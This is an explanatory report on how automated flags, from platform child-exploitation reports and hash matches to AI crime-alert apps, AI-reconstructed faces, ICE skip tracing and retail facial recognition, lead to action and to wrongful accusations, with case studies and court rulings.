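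The REPORT Act, a 2024 law, extended companies' duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement (communicating with a child in order to commit a sexual offence). Platforms made 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Enticement reports more than doubled in a year, to 1.4 million. NCMEC considers the trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a crime that platforms had underreported.

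A company can comply with the law by sending a report that is of little use. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, quotes NCMEC as saying that the law does not specify what information a report must include. In 2025, only 4% of the reports from the dating app Grindr contained any location. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* also lists NCMEC's complaints that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, and that Meta had not dealt with false positives from a program that looks for users who lie about their age.

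### Task forces that declined Meta's tips

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than any other company. In New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, NCMEC's Fallon McNulty testified that she had written to the company in 2023 to say that its reports lacked credibility with the police. Meta kept reporting the same viral images and memes. Its reports on hacked accounts named only the original owner, which led investigators to a dead end. About two-thirds of the country's task forces declined Meta's tips at the time because of their poor quality (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*).

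A task force that refuses a company's tips also loses the good ones, but the refusals may have been reasonable for investigators who had no quick way to tell which tips were good.

Meta's lawyers stressed its long support for NCMEC. Under cross-examination, McNulty agreed that the law lets companies choose what to put in a report and said Meta's reports had improved over roughly the past two years. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of information, though it is unclear whether these figures cover all reports or only those about enticement and trafficking. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company works "tirelessly to protect children" and would keep refining its reports.

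A large number of reports doesn't show that a platform is safe, either. Brian Levine, a computer scientist who testified for the state, described internal Meta documents about some 8 million accounts known for inappropriate interactions with children. About 31% of those accounts' friends were minors, whom the account holders had found through Meta's recommendations.

In early 2026, NCMEC noted better reports from Amazon, Grindr and the AI company xAI. In August it told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had "significantly" improved. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, people at Amazon now check web images before the company reports them, and xAI has resubmitted old reports with more details about the users. The committee has an interest in presenting its inquiry as a success, and its summary lists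 new procedures but not the share of reports that are now correct.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* says that Meta is adding port numbers to its reports. This change could help police avoid searching the wrong home, because many customers of an internet provider can share one IP address at the same time, and the port number helps the provider tell them apart.

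### When police need a warrant to look

What police may do with a file can also depend on whether a platform's employee opened it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a judge's warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. If a private party has already searched something, officers may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they don't go beyond it. In a 1984 case, FedEx workers found white powder in a damaged package, and the Supreme Court held that federal agents could look inside again without a warrant. In a 1980 case, people who received films by mistake had read the explicit labels but had not watched the films. The Court held that the FBI needed a warrant to play them.

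Once a Google employee has viewed a file, police can generally view it too, even if the employee looked at it carelessly. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to view files that only software has matched. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required one in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). The Second Circuit, which includes New York, did the same in *United States v. Maher* (2024), because officers who looked at the image learned more than Google's automated search had revealed. The Fourth Circuit joined them in the Lowers case in March 2026. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits ruled the other way in 2018 and 2020, and the Eleventh, which covers Florida, agreed with those two in the Brillhart case in July 2026.

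The disagreement is partly about what a hash is. Thacker compares an unopened file to a sealed envelope, arguing that a hash doesn't describe what is inside and that an employee who once looked at another customer's file has not looked at this one. Newsom replies that a hash is calculated from the image's entire content, so a match shows that a person has already judged the same picture. He adds that a computer is less likely than a person to confuse two images.

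Newsom's argument is strong for exact matches, but Google does not always use them. In the Lowers case, a Google employee stated that its system finds "exact or very similar" images. The prosecution had said no hearing was needed and offered no evidence of how accurate the system was. On appeal, its lawyer cited the figure of one in 9.2 quintillion from other cases. That figure is little help in judging the accuracy of a system that also accepts similar images. Pan's court left the question open in the Johnson case because Google might have made an inexact match, and the court knew of no ruling that had allowed a warrantless search on that basis.

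The Supreme Court has so far ruled only on a neighbouring issue. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from Google. Two defendants have asked it to consider reported files:

- Michael Gasper's case began with a video that Snapchat flagged. The first person to view it was a state employee, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin. Wisconsin's highest court held in January 2026 that the state did not need a warrant, Courthouse News reports, and the docket for the Supreme Court's *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) records his petition in April.
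- Adam Blocker lost in the Seventh Circuit, which held that he had given up his rights by accepting a company's terms of service. His lawyers, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Blocker v. United States*, argued in October that the location ruling undermines that reasoning.

A warrant requirement may do little for someone whom a program has wrongly flagged. The judge normally sees a description of the match, not the picture, and in the Johnson case a magistrate thought the match alone was enough for a warrant. The requirement does at least make the police explain why they trust the flag, but it also stops an officer from opening an innocent family photograph and closing the case immediately. A violation does not necessarily help the defendant either. The courts let prosecutors use the evidence against both Lowers and Johnson, even though one court found an illegal search and the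 other assumed there had been one.

### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them. The pictures were new, so the software had no known copy to match.

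Google's process included a human reviewer, and the company later said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs. The reviewers had the images but not the nurse's request or the diagnosis. Google closed Mark's account and reported him. He lost his email, photographs and phone number, which Google also provided. He appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google refused to restore the account.

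The San Francisco police obtained warrants for Mark's Google data, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark but couldn't, because Google had shut off Mark's phone number and email address. Mark asked him to tell Google that he was innocent, but the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark then sent Google the police report, but the company still did not restore his account. It also pointed to a video in his account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark did not remember making.

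The police could clear Mark because they had evidence that the reviewers lacked. The law required Google to report him, but not to reconsider after the police cleared him.

### False reports and missed abuse

The usual argument for a low threshold is that missing a child in danger is far worse than investigating an innocent adult. The harm from a missed case can be extreme. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who took their own lives after blackmailers threatened them over sexual images. Even a mistaken search of a family's home seems less harmful.

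But the argument holds only if extra reports lead to extra rescues. Suppose a task force can investigate 200 reports a month and can't tell which are right before investigating them. A platform sends it 400 reports, half of them right, so it finds about 100 real cases. The platform then lowers its threshold and sends 2,000 reports, 300 of them right. The platform has detected 100 more offenders, but the task force can still investigate only 200 reports, so it finds about 30 real cases, 70 fewer than before.

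Good triage can prevent much of that loss, so a location, a chat history or a note that a person has viewed the file can be more useful than another thousand reports. A low threshold for flagging is also easier to defend when a flag leads only to a private review than when it leads directly to a police report and a closed account.

Reviewing material before reporting it does cause delay, and a company that sees signs that a child is in immediate danger has good reason to report first. Amazon's web images were not urgent in that way, and its staff eventually still had to check more than a million of them after the reports had gone to NCMEC.

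## What happens when alerts go to neighbours, volunteers and paid trackers?

A detective who receives a CyberTipline report can get a warrant, question people and close the case. Other alerts go to people who have no such powers and no duty to check. Phone apps tell residents about crimes nearby, strangers online use AI to identify suspects, and the US immigration service pays private companies to find out where people live. Few of the people who act on this information answer to the public if it is wrong.

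### Alerts made from police radio

American dispatchers send out police and fire crews by radio, and anyone can listen to a channel that isn't encrypted. Crime-alert apps monitor these channels automatically. According to the Athol Daily News, CrimeRadar, a free app from Scoopz, transcribes the broadcasts, uses generative AI to summarise them and puts the summaries on a map. More software then checks the address and screens the post. TownTalk, which publishes the app in Apple's store, advertises that users can also play the original recording.

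Some mistakes start when an app transcribes police radio incorrectly. An officer from Bend, Oregon, was in Redmond for "Shop with a Cop", a charity event where police take children to buy toys. Tangermann reports in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* that CrimeRadar turned this into "shot with a cop" and suggested that someone had shot an officer. In April 2026, the police chief in Orange, Massachusetts, sent a car to check whether a particular person was at the town hall. The app got the person's name wrong and produced a report of a "shooter at Town Hall".

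Alerts can also contain geographical errors. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) describes a false alert that a teenager had been shot in Columbia, Missouri. The app attributed the report to dispatchers in three counties, none of which covers Columbia, and mentioned a "Genevieve County", which does not exist in the state.

An accurate transcript can mislead too. *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reports that an AI-generated alert in July 2026 about an officer shooting in Waco, Texas, came from a training exercise. Even a genuine dispatch usually repeats a caller's claim before any officer has looked into it, and the app then adds its own errors.

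BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, reported in December 2025 that CrimeRadar had sent false alerts in six states. Scoopz acknowledged "serious transcription issues", according to Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation* (2026). These cases don't show how often the app is wrong, because local news has little reason to report an accurate alert. The Athol Daily News did find one that was right except for the time, about a man with a bread knife in a shop in Greenfield, Massachusetts. The time given was three hours early, which is the difference between Eastern and Pacific time.

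Scoopz says users value the app for peace of mind and for helping them avoid trouble. An unreliable alert can still be useful if the reader responds only by taking a different street home. Such alerts may also make people more fearful. KBIA cites a 2023 study in which users of neighbourhood crime apps thought local crime was higher than non-users did, even where official figures were identical. However, worried people may be more likely to install such an app.

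An alert does more harm when it points to a particular person. On 28 May 2026, Jeremy Moen of Park Rapids, Minnesota, shouted "Don't make me put hands on you" while trying to get his cousin's eight-year-old stepson out of the water at a park. Moen says police logged the resulting call as an "officer assist" and CrimeRadar published it as a sex crime. Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps* reports that police filed no charges, according to officials. Moen says he is now afraid to walk his dog. He has complained to the state's attorney general but has struggled to find a lawyer. It is unsettled whether an app is liable for an alert its own software wrote.

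### Who corrects a false alert

These cases expose gaps in Scoopz's safeguards. The company says a person reviews especially sensitive incidents, such as those involving children, but it is unclear whether anyone reviewed Moen's case, which involved a child. The report of a gunman at Orange Town Hall did not meet the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents", although few dispatches could be more serious.

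CrimeRadar automatically removes an alert if enough users mark it as wrong, and staff will correct or remove one if the police object. Nobody did either for the Orange report. Moen says his alert stayed up for two weeks, which is as long as the app displays any incident, so it may have expired.

Users are asked to correct alerts about events they mostly didn't see. The recording can help, but only with what was said over the radio. In the Bend audio, a careful listener can make out "Shop with a Cop". In Longmont, Colorado, the audio attached to an alert about an apartment fire gave no location, and the city had received no report of such a fire, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*.

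Police have done much of the correcting, though they had no part in writing the alerts. The Orange chief learned of the supposed gunman when police in the next town rang to ask about a social media post they had heard about. Greenfield's dispatch supervisor warns that residents who call to check an alert can tie up staff needed for emergencies. One Colorado fire district plans to move to a radio channel that the public can't hear, which would prevent both false and accurate alerts based on its traffic.

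Police can also deny an alert without being able to stop it. In December 2026 the police chief of Delmont, Pennsylvania, told residents that the robberies, assaults and shootings in alerts from Life360, a location-sharing app, had never happened. He did not know how or why the app was producing the alerts, according to WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026). Nobody has established whether AI was involved. Removing an alert from an app doesn't remove copies users have already posted on Facebook.

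### Citizen, with and without AI

Citizen, a larger app of the same kind, had employees prepare its alerts. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reported that AI was now sending the first notification by itself. One source said the priority was speed. One alert turned a "motor vehicle accident" into a "murder vehicle accident", and others included people's names and licence plates. Staff added context and deleted private details after the alerts went out.

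Citizen still employed people to look at the alerts, but alerts no longer needed anyone's approval before they went out. Staff could correct the version in the app, but users might already have read the original on their phones. Citizen had also recently laid off more than a dozen unionised employees, and some of 404 Media's sources linked the layoffs to its use of AI.

Citizen pays some users up to $400 to film at the scene of an incident, according to *完蛋，我被罪犯包围了，一款App如何吓哭美国人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Such a payment rewards people for getting there and recording, whether or not the alert was right.

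Yet people, not software, made Citizen's best-known false accusation. In May 2021, during a wildfire in Los Angeles, the app's chief executive, Andrew Frame, pushed the company to offer $30,000 for information leading to the arrest of a suspected arsonist. The company named a man as the culprit on its livestream and sent notifications to more than 800,000 users, the police news site Law Officer reports. The man was innocent, and police later arrested someone else.

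Citizen's leadership decided to accuse the man and offer a reward for finding him, and the company's software delivered the accusation to users. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer had been able to overrule the chief executive. The reward also gave users a reason to look for the man but no reason to look for evidence that he was innocent. Citizen could withdraw the offer, but it could not ensure that everyone who had seen his picture also saw the correction.

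### Face matches from private cameras in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a nonprofit in New Orleans, sent its alerts to trained police officers, but the network that produced the alerts was loosely supervised. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property, whose owners volunteer and pay an annual fee to take part. Lagarde added live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 cameras now have it, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

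The software compares passing faces with "hot lists" of about 250 people. Police or other agencies want some of them, and Lagarde is tracking others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime. On busy days the software produces hundreds of matches. When it finds one, a computer voice tells the staff which list the person is on. Lagarde said one "Tier Two" alert meant someone recently seen with a gun and involved in gang activity.

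From early 2023 until April 2025, matches also went straight to officers' phones. Biometric Update reports at least 34 arrests after such alerts. A 2022 city ordinance restricted facial recognition and required the police to report on its use every quarter, but the reports left out these arrests and nobody told the city council about them. The council so had no chance to ask how many alerts had identified the wrong person, and no such figure is public.

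An officer who received an alert might catch a match error, but not a listing error. Lagarde says he requires a case number for each facial recognition request from law enforcement, to show that the investigation is genuine. This limits who can request a search, but it doesn't restrict whom Lagarde can add to the list himself.

Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because any owner can unplug a camera. But people walking past the cameras can't opt out, and only Project NOLA can take someone off a hot list. The law professor Ryan Calo compares the arrangement to a "shell game", because constitutional limits on police tracking may not apply when private citizens do the watching.

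The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might have broken the ordinance. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the pause first covered the district that includes the French Quarter, then the whole city a few weeks later. Some cooperation continued, and Project NOLA's cameras helped in the search for ten men who escaped from the city's jail on 16 May. The Washington Post exposed the alerts the same month.

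The council then considered an ordinance that would have allowed police to work with such networks under new rules and reporting requirements. Opponents argued that it would authorise mass surveillance (Agaro, 2025, *Project Dystopia*). After several postponements, the ordinance's co-author withdrew it (Axios, 2025, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*). In December, Project NOLA was still running searches for state and federal agencies. It was also sending the city's police what Lagarde calls "unsolicited" tips about people it knew the police were looking for.

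Police lost the instant alerts, while the public got neither a ban on the cameras nor the proposed reporting rules. Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana said the city had "defaulted to a private model". Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* that the city refused in September 2026 to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing. That decision concerned public money, while Project NOLA runs on private cameras.

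### AI-invented faces

Project NOLA compares pictures of real faces, but in January 2026 people on social media tried to identify a man from a face that AI had partly made up. An immigration agent had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January. Videos showed the agent wearing a mask, and users asked AI tools, including xAI's chatbot Grok, to remove it.

NPR reported that the resulting pictures spread with the name Steve Grove. Strangers targeted at least two men with that name, the owner of a gun shop in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Neither was involved in the shooting, and journalists later identified the agent as someone else.

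A mask hides the mouth, the jaw and much of the nose, so the video contained almost no information about them. An image generator fills the gap with features that look plausible next to the visible eyes and forehead. Many different faces would fit equally well, so a second attempt would usually produce a different one. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that neither AI nor any other technique could accurately reconstruct a half-covered face.

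Carefully comparing Grove's photograph with the AI picture would not have helped, because the picture was invented and the comparison could show only whether he resembled it. A shop worker who compares a customer with a real photograph of a thief is testing whether they are the same person. The AI picture's sharpness made this difference harder to notice, since people could have seen that a blurred image was missing details.

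Nobody had organised these enforcers. They saw a picture and a name, and their only reward was other users' attention. As in an information cascade, each new post could look like confirmation even though it relied on the same invented face. xAI could have blocked further requests and platforms could have deleted copies, but no single person or company controlled every copy, so nobody could withdraw the accusation.

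### Paid address-checkers for US immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a much more formal arrangement, hiring companies for *skip tracing*, which is finding someone through records, online searches and visits in person. Debt collectors have long used the same methods. The contractors are hired to confirm where people live or work, though critics call them bounty hunters. ICE's own officers make the arrests.

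ICE sends a contractor a list of names with details such as dates of birth and possible addresses. The contractor searches databases, increasingly with AI, and may send someone to photograph a person's home or workplace. Each contractor can receive up to 50,000 names a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the American Immigration Council, a nonprofit. The names come from a pool of 1.5 million people.

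The sums in news reports differ widely because many are upper limits. 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants* described the original limit. In November 2025 ICE dropped that limit and offered each contractor up to $281.25 million, with a guaranteed first order of at least $7.5 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants* reports that in December ICE signed two-year contracts with 13 companies, worth up to $1.2 billion in total.

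The orders ICE actually placed were far smaller, totalling $19.0 million across all the companies by early 2026, according to the contract record in HigherGov's *DHS ICE Skip Tracing Services*. One contractor, Constellation, received a first order of about $767,000, a tenth of the supposed minimum. But the programme is growing. On 26 August 2026 ICE ordered another $57.1 million of work from 14 companies, and Constellation's new order was exactly three times its first, according to contracting records described in Isenberg's *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* (2026).

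ICE has also bought AI for the search. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* found records of payments of hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87. The company sells "AI agents", programs that it claims can track people and map their relatives and associates with little human direction. AI Solutions 87, whose listed address is a family house in Wisconsin, could earn more than $48 million under its contract.

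The least certain part is a pilot that would pay former police officers and soldiers $300 for each address they verify. 404 Media's *Contractor Recruiting People on LinkedIn to Physically Track Immigrants for ICE* describes the plan based on an account from someone briefed on it, and reports that recruiters approached some candidates on LinkedIn and promised them vehicles. The pilot did not seem to require a private investigator's licence. It is not publicly known whether it has paid anyone or how many of the addresses were right.

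### What the address-checkers are paid to find

There is a reasonable case for checking addresses in person before an arrest, because commercial and online data can be wrong or out of date, as Biometric Update points out. A visit may reveal that the person moved years ago, but it can also miss a move. In the Lowers case, police watched a house for four months and then searched it after the man they wanted had moved out.

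Much depends on what the contractor gains by finding nothing. Companies receive a fixed price per case and bonuses for speed and accuracy, according to WIRED's *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms*. They can earn a bonus for verifying someone's location within one or two weeks. Officials told contractors that "the overall desire is to complete cases as quickly as possible", according to The Marshall Project (2026), citing The Washington Post. The president of Fraud Inc., a contractor run from a flat in Texas, told Scripps News that he aimed to find as many people as possible to earn the bonuses.

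A bonus for accuracy could balance the pressure for speed, but only if somebody discovers the mistakes. A time-stamped photograph proves that a checker visited a house but doesn't prove that the right person lives there. Suppose a company gets 50,000 names in a month, confirms addresses for half of them and is wrong about 2% of those. Officers would then have 500 wrong addresses, each of which could lead them to an unrelated family's home.

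Contractors also work from exported case files and have no direct access to ICE's systems. They can report that an address is wrong, but they can't tell whether the person should be on the list. The people they look for may not know about the search, in which case they can't object. The contracts are not public, and the American Immigration Council found in April 2026 that ICE had not disclosed how it checks the information or corrects errors.

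One contractor, BI Incorporated, belongs to GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centres, so the group can earn money from both finding people and detaining them. BI's skip-tracing contract alone could bring in $121 million by 2027, according to The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025). In January 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill against the use of private bounty hunters in immigration enforcement, but ICE was still expanding the programme seven months later.

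### Volunteers who report women to the police in Iran

With Iran's Nazer app, a person raises the flag and software helps with enforcement, the reverse of the usual order. A March 2025 report by the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran describes how police and members of the public vetted by the authorities can use the app to report a woman in a vehicle for not wearing the compulsory headscarf. They enter the licence plate, place and time.

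The app then flags the vehicle to the police and triggers a text message warning its registered owner that the police may impound the vehicle if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to cover women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. The mission also reported that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university and used drones to watch for women without headscarves.

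A computer can confirm that a licence plate exists and look up the owner, but this doesn't verify what the volunteer claims to have seen. A volunteer who misreads a digit can send the warning to the wrong person. Even when the plate is right, the owner may not have been in the car. A taxi driver may lose the vehicle because of what a passenger was wearing, which gives the driver a reason to police passengers too.

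The state rewards the volunteers with official approval. The mission, which calls this kind of reporting state-sponsored vigilantism, says the state presents it as a civic responsibility. The authorities choose who may report and can withdraw a flag, so the owner has to seek a correction from the same state that recruited the accuser. More accurate reports would spare some people a false warning, but they would also help the state punish more women for what they wear.

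## What happens when shop and school staff act on camera alerts?

British retailers that use Facewatch choose which of their staff may add a customer to the watchlist, much as Iran's authorities choose who may report a driver. The worker who later acts on the entry may be in another company's shop. More than 125 retailers with thousands of stores use the system, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*.

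Theft and violence are a serious problem for shop staff. In *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, cites an industry estimate of almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents against shop staff a year.

### From a report in one shop to an approach in another

Much of the public detail about how people get onto Facewatch's list comes from a complaint that the law firm AWO drafted in 2022 for Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group. SmarterArticles summarises the complaint. Facewatch has changed some of its practices since 2022.

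An authorised worker starts the process by reporting an incident, with a date, a photograph, the person's name if known and a short summary. In 2022, the user guide allowed reports about incidents up to two years old, and the categories included "urban explorer" and "other" as well as theft. The worker must confirm that the information is accurate, but doesn't need a police report or a conviction.

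Facewatch then shares the entry with other shops nearby. According to the complaint, the radius was eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. A 46-mile radius covers an area about four-fifths the size of Wales, so one worker's report could affect where someone shops across a region.

When a customer walks in, two face-matching algorithms compare the camera image with the list, one after the other. A human reviewer then checks the match. If the reviewer approves it, a worker in the shop gets an alert, looks at the pictures, decides whether they match and may approach the customer.

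Each of these checks answers a different question:

| Who or what decides | Question | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who reports the incident | Did this person do something wrong? | Whether anyone else would agree |
| Algorithms and reviewer | Is this the face on the list? | Whether the entry is true |
| Worker who receives the alert | Which customer is the person in the alert? | Whether the entry is true |

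### Byron Long and Warren Rajah

On 9 April 2025, Byron Long, 66, bought seven packets of cat treats for £7 at a B&M shop in Cardiff. Someone at the shop reported that he had stolen goods worth £75. When he came back on 29 April, the camera system recognised him, and a staff member told him in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave.

This was a listing error, because the system correctly matched Long to a false entry. Long asked what he was supposed to have taken, and the staff couldn't tell him. He eventually obtained the shop's video, which showed him paying. The BBC's *Man 'branded a thief' after shop's facial recognition error* reports that he had been told the shop would delete the footage in three days. Without the footage, he would have had no way to prove his innocence. The accusation could have lasted much longer, since Facewatch's chief executive said in 2022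 that the company kept repeat offenders' images for a year after their last offence.

Facewatch said that its system had "worked exactly as it should" and blamed human error. The face matching did work as it should, but Facewatch also designed the process for adding people to the list, which let an entry take effect without a second person watching the video. Shipton reports in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case* (2026) that the company suspended the user who had made the entry. The suspension stops that user from making another false report but adds no check on reports by other users.

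In Warren Rajah's case, in 2026, the error came after the alert. According to Sainsbury's, as reported by Asian Trader, the offender in the alert really had entered the shop, so neither the list nor the match was at fault. But a worker still had to find the suspect among customers who had moved on from the camera at the door. Facewatch's reviewer could not check that step because it took place after the review.

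Of the three members of staff who approached Rajah, one compared his face with the picture and nodded to the other two. They seem to have relied on her judgement, so having three people there did not provide three separate checks.

Facewatch told Rajah that it "did not play any part" in what had happened, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. No alert had named him, but without an alert from the system, the staff would not have been looking for a suspect. Sainsbury's, like B&M, blamed human error.

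The label "human error" therefore covers two failures that need different remedies. Long needed someone to watch the till footage before his picture went on the list. Rajah needed the staff to compare faces more carefully, or at least to ask him a question before they took his shopping. The label does not identify which step to fix, and it blames a shop worker rather than the way the companies organised the work.

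Neither case was unique. Other shoppers who seem to have been victims of listing errors include:

- a 64-year-old woman whom Home Bargains accused of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone”* (2025);
- Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old whom a Home Bargains in Chester told to leave in February 2026. The telephone number on the Facewatch poster played a recording that told him to send an email. He learned that the system had linked him to a theft only after he made a formal request for his data;
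- a woman whom Budgens accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not visited the shop for months, according to TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*.

Sainsbury's has repeated the kind of mistake made in Rajah's case. After an incident in August 2026, it blamed human error and said that a trained manager reviews every match. Asian Trader reports that when a customer complains, the company asks Facewatch to suspend the system in that shop while it investigates and, if necessary, retrains staff. In November, staff in Bromley confused Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, with someone the system had flagged. They escorted her out and banned her from Sainsbury's shops nationwide, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026). A manager can review a match, confirm that the listed person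 is in the shop, and still pick out the wrong customer.

These cases show how the process can fail, but not how often.

### What 99.98% accuracy leaves out

Facewatch and Sainsbury's answer most complaints by citing the same 99.98% accuracy figure. SmarterArticles points out that this claim rests on the company's own judgement of matches made in use, not on an independent test.

If the 99.98% figure is the share of alerts that are correct, about 11 of the 55,462 alerts that Facewatch sent in May 2026 would have been false matches, which would be a very good result. If it is instead the share of all visitors that the system handles correctly, there could be up to 200 false alerts for every million innocent customers.

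Even on the better reading, the figure measures only the matching, so the alerts in Long's and Rajah's cases would both count as successes. The figure that matters to a customer is the share of approaches in which staff stopped the right person for something that person had done. To calculate it, retailers would have to record every approach and check a random sample of list entries against the original evidence.

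Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that facial recognition companies themselves recognise watchlist management as a pitfall.

### The regulator's findings

The ICO examined Facewatch before any of these incidents. In February 2022 it told the company that Facewatch had failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against the rights of the people it scanned. The ICO (2023) listed eight provisions of data protection law that Facewatch had breached, including those on fairness, data retention, criminal offence data and children's rights, but accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate reason to use the technology.

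Facewatch cooperated and promised changes, and in March 2023 the ICO closed the case without a penalty. The ICO's deputy commissioner wrote that the company had agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who committed significant offences, appoint a data protection officer and keep vulnerable people off the list (Bonner, 2023). In May the ICO updated Bonner's post to say that the decision was "not a blanket approval" of Facewatch or of live facial recognition.

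The later cases raise doubts about how well those promises worked. An allegation about paracetamol worth less than £1 is hard to call a significant offence, though a shop might have believed it was one of several.

The ICO had warned Facewatch that it would look at the matter again if it received reports of further incidents. Big Brother Watch complained about Long's treatment, and by February 2026 the ICO was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch.

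In July 2026 the ICO advised small retailers that they may use facial recognition but must meet a "high bar", because the cameras scan everyone and may identify the wrong person. The law firm Wiggin explains that a shop must show that it has considered less intrusive alternatives and that the technology is necessary to prevent crime.

### More shops, and a link to the police

Retailers have kept expanding their use of facial recognition. Sainsbury's started with trials in Sydenham and Bath, had Facewatch in 55 shops by July 2026 and planned to install it in up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

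The company says that recorded incidents fell by 46% where it used the system and that 90% of the people identified did not return, as SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reports. If most of those people were thieves, this benefits staff. But the 90% would also include any innocent customers who were frightened away. Long has not gone back to the Cardiff shop either, so B&M could count him as a success by the same measure.

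Tesco plans to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Non-live systems search recorded images after an incident instead of alerting staff when someone enters. This gives people more time to check a match, but they can still connect the wrong person to a theft.

On 30 June 2026, Facewatch announced a platform that would also notify police officers the moment one of the "most serious" offenders entered a shop, according to Asian Trader's *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability*. The company says alerts arrive within four seconds. If that time includes a human check, the reviewer has at most four seconds to compare the faces. Stan reports in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (2026) that civil liberties groups called the plan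 a "dangerous escalation".

A pilot of the platform, Facewatch Live, began on 23 October, according to SmarterArticles. It combines incident reports, video and witness statements into case files and sends them to participating police forces. Facewatch has declined to say which forces are taking part, or how many.

A case file could be a better basis for action than an alert. An officer who received Long's file and watched the till footage would have seen him pay. This safeguard works only if the shop includes the right footage and the officer watches it. In *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), Big Brother Watch predicts that shops will send images with little context and without the knowledge of the people in them. The group also says the ICO found officers in London using a similar platform without authorisation and unlawfully sharing personal information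 about three children.

### The supermarket trial in New Zealand

A 2024 trial by Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, produced much better evidence. The company used live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets for about six months. The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, monitored the trial and published his findings in June 2025.

Foodstuffs restricted the list more tightly than Facewatch does. Staff could add people only for seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence, and could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Each supermarket kept its own list and did not share it, so a false entry could get a customer thrown out of one shop but not every shop in the region. The system deleted almost all faces that were not on the list within a minute.

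At first, the program sent an alert when it rated the similarity of two faces at 90% or more. Foodstuffs raised the threshold to 92.5% during the trial to reduce mistakes. Two trained staff members then had to agree on the match before anyone approached the customer.

| Result of the trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of the same people | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
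| Alerts that staff confirmed | 1,208 |
| Recorded misidentifications of customers | 9 |

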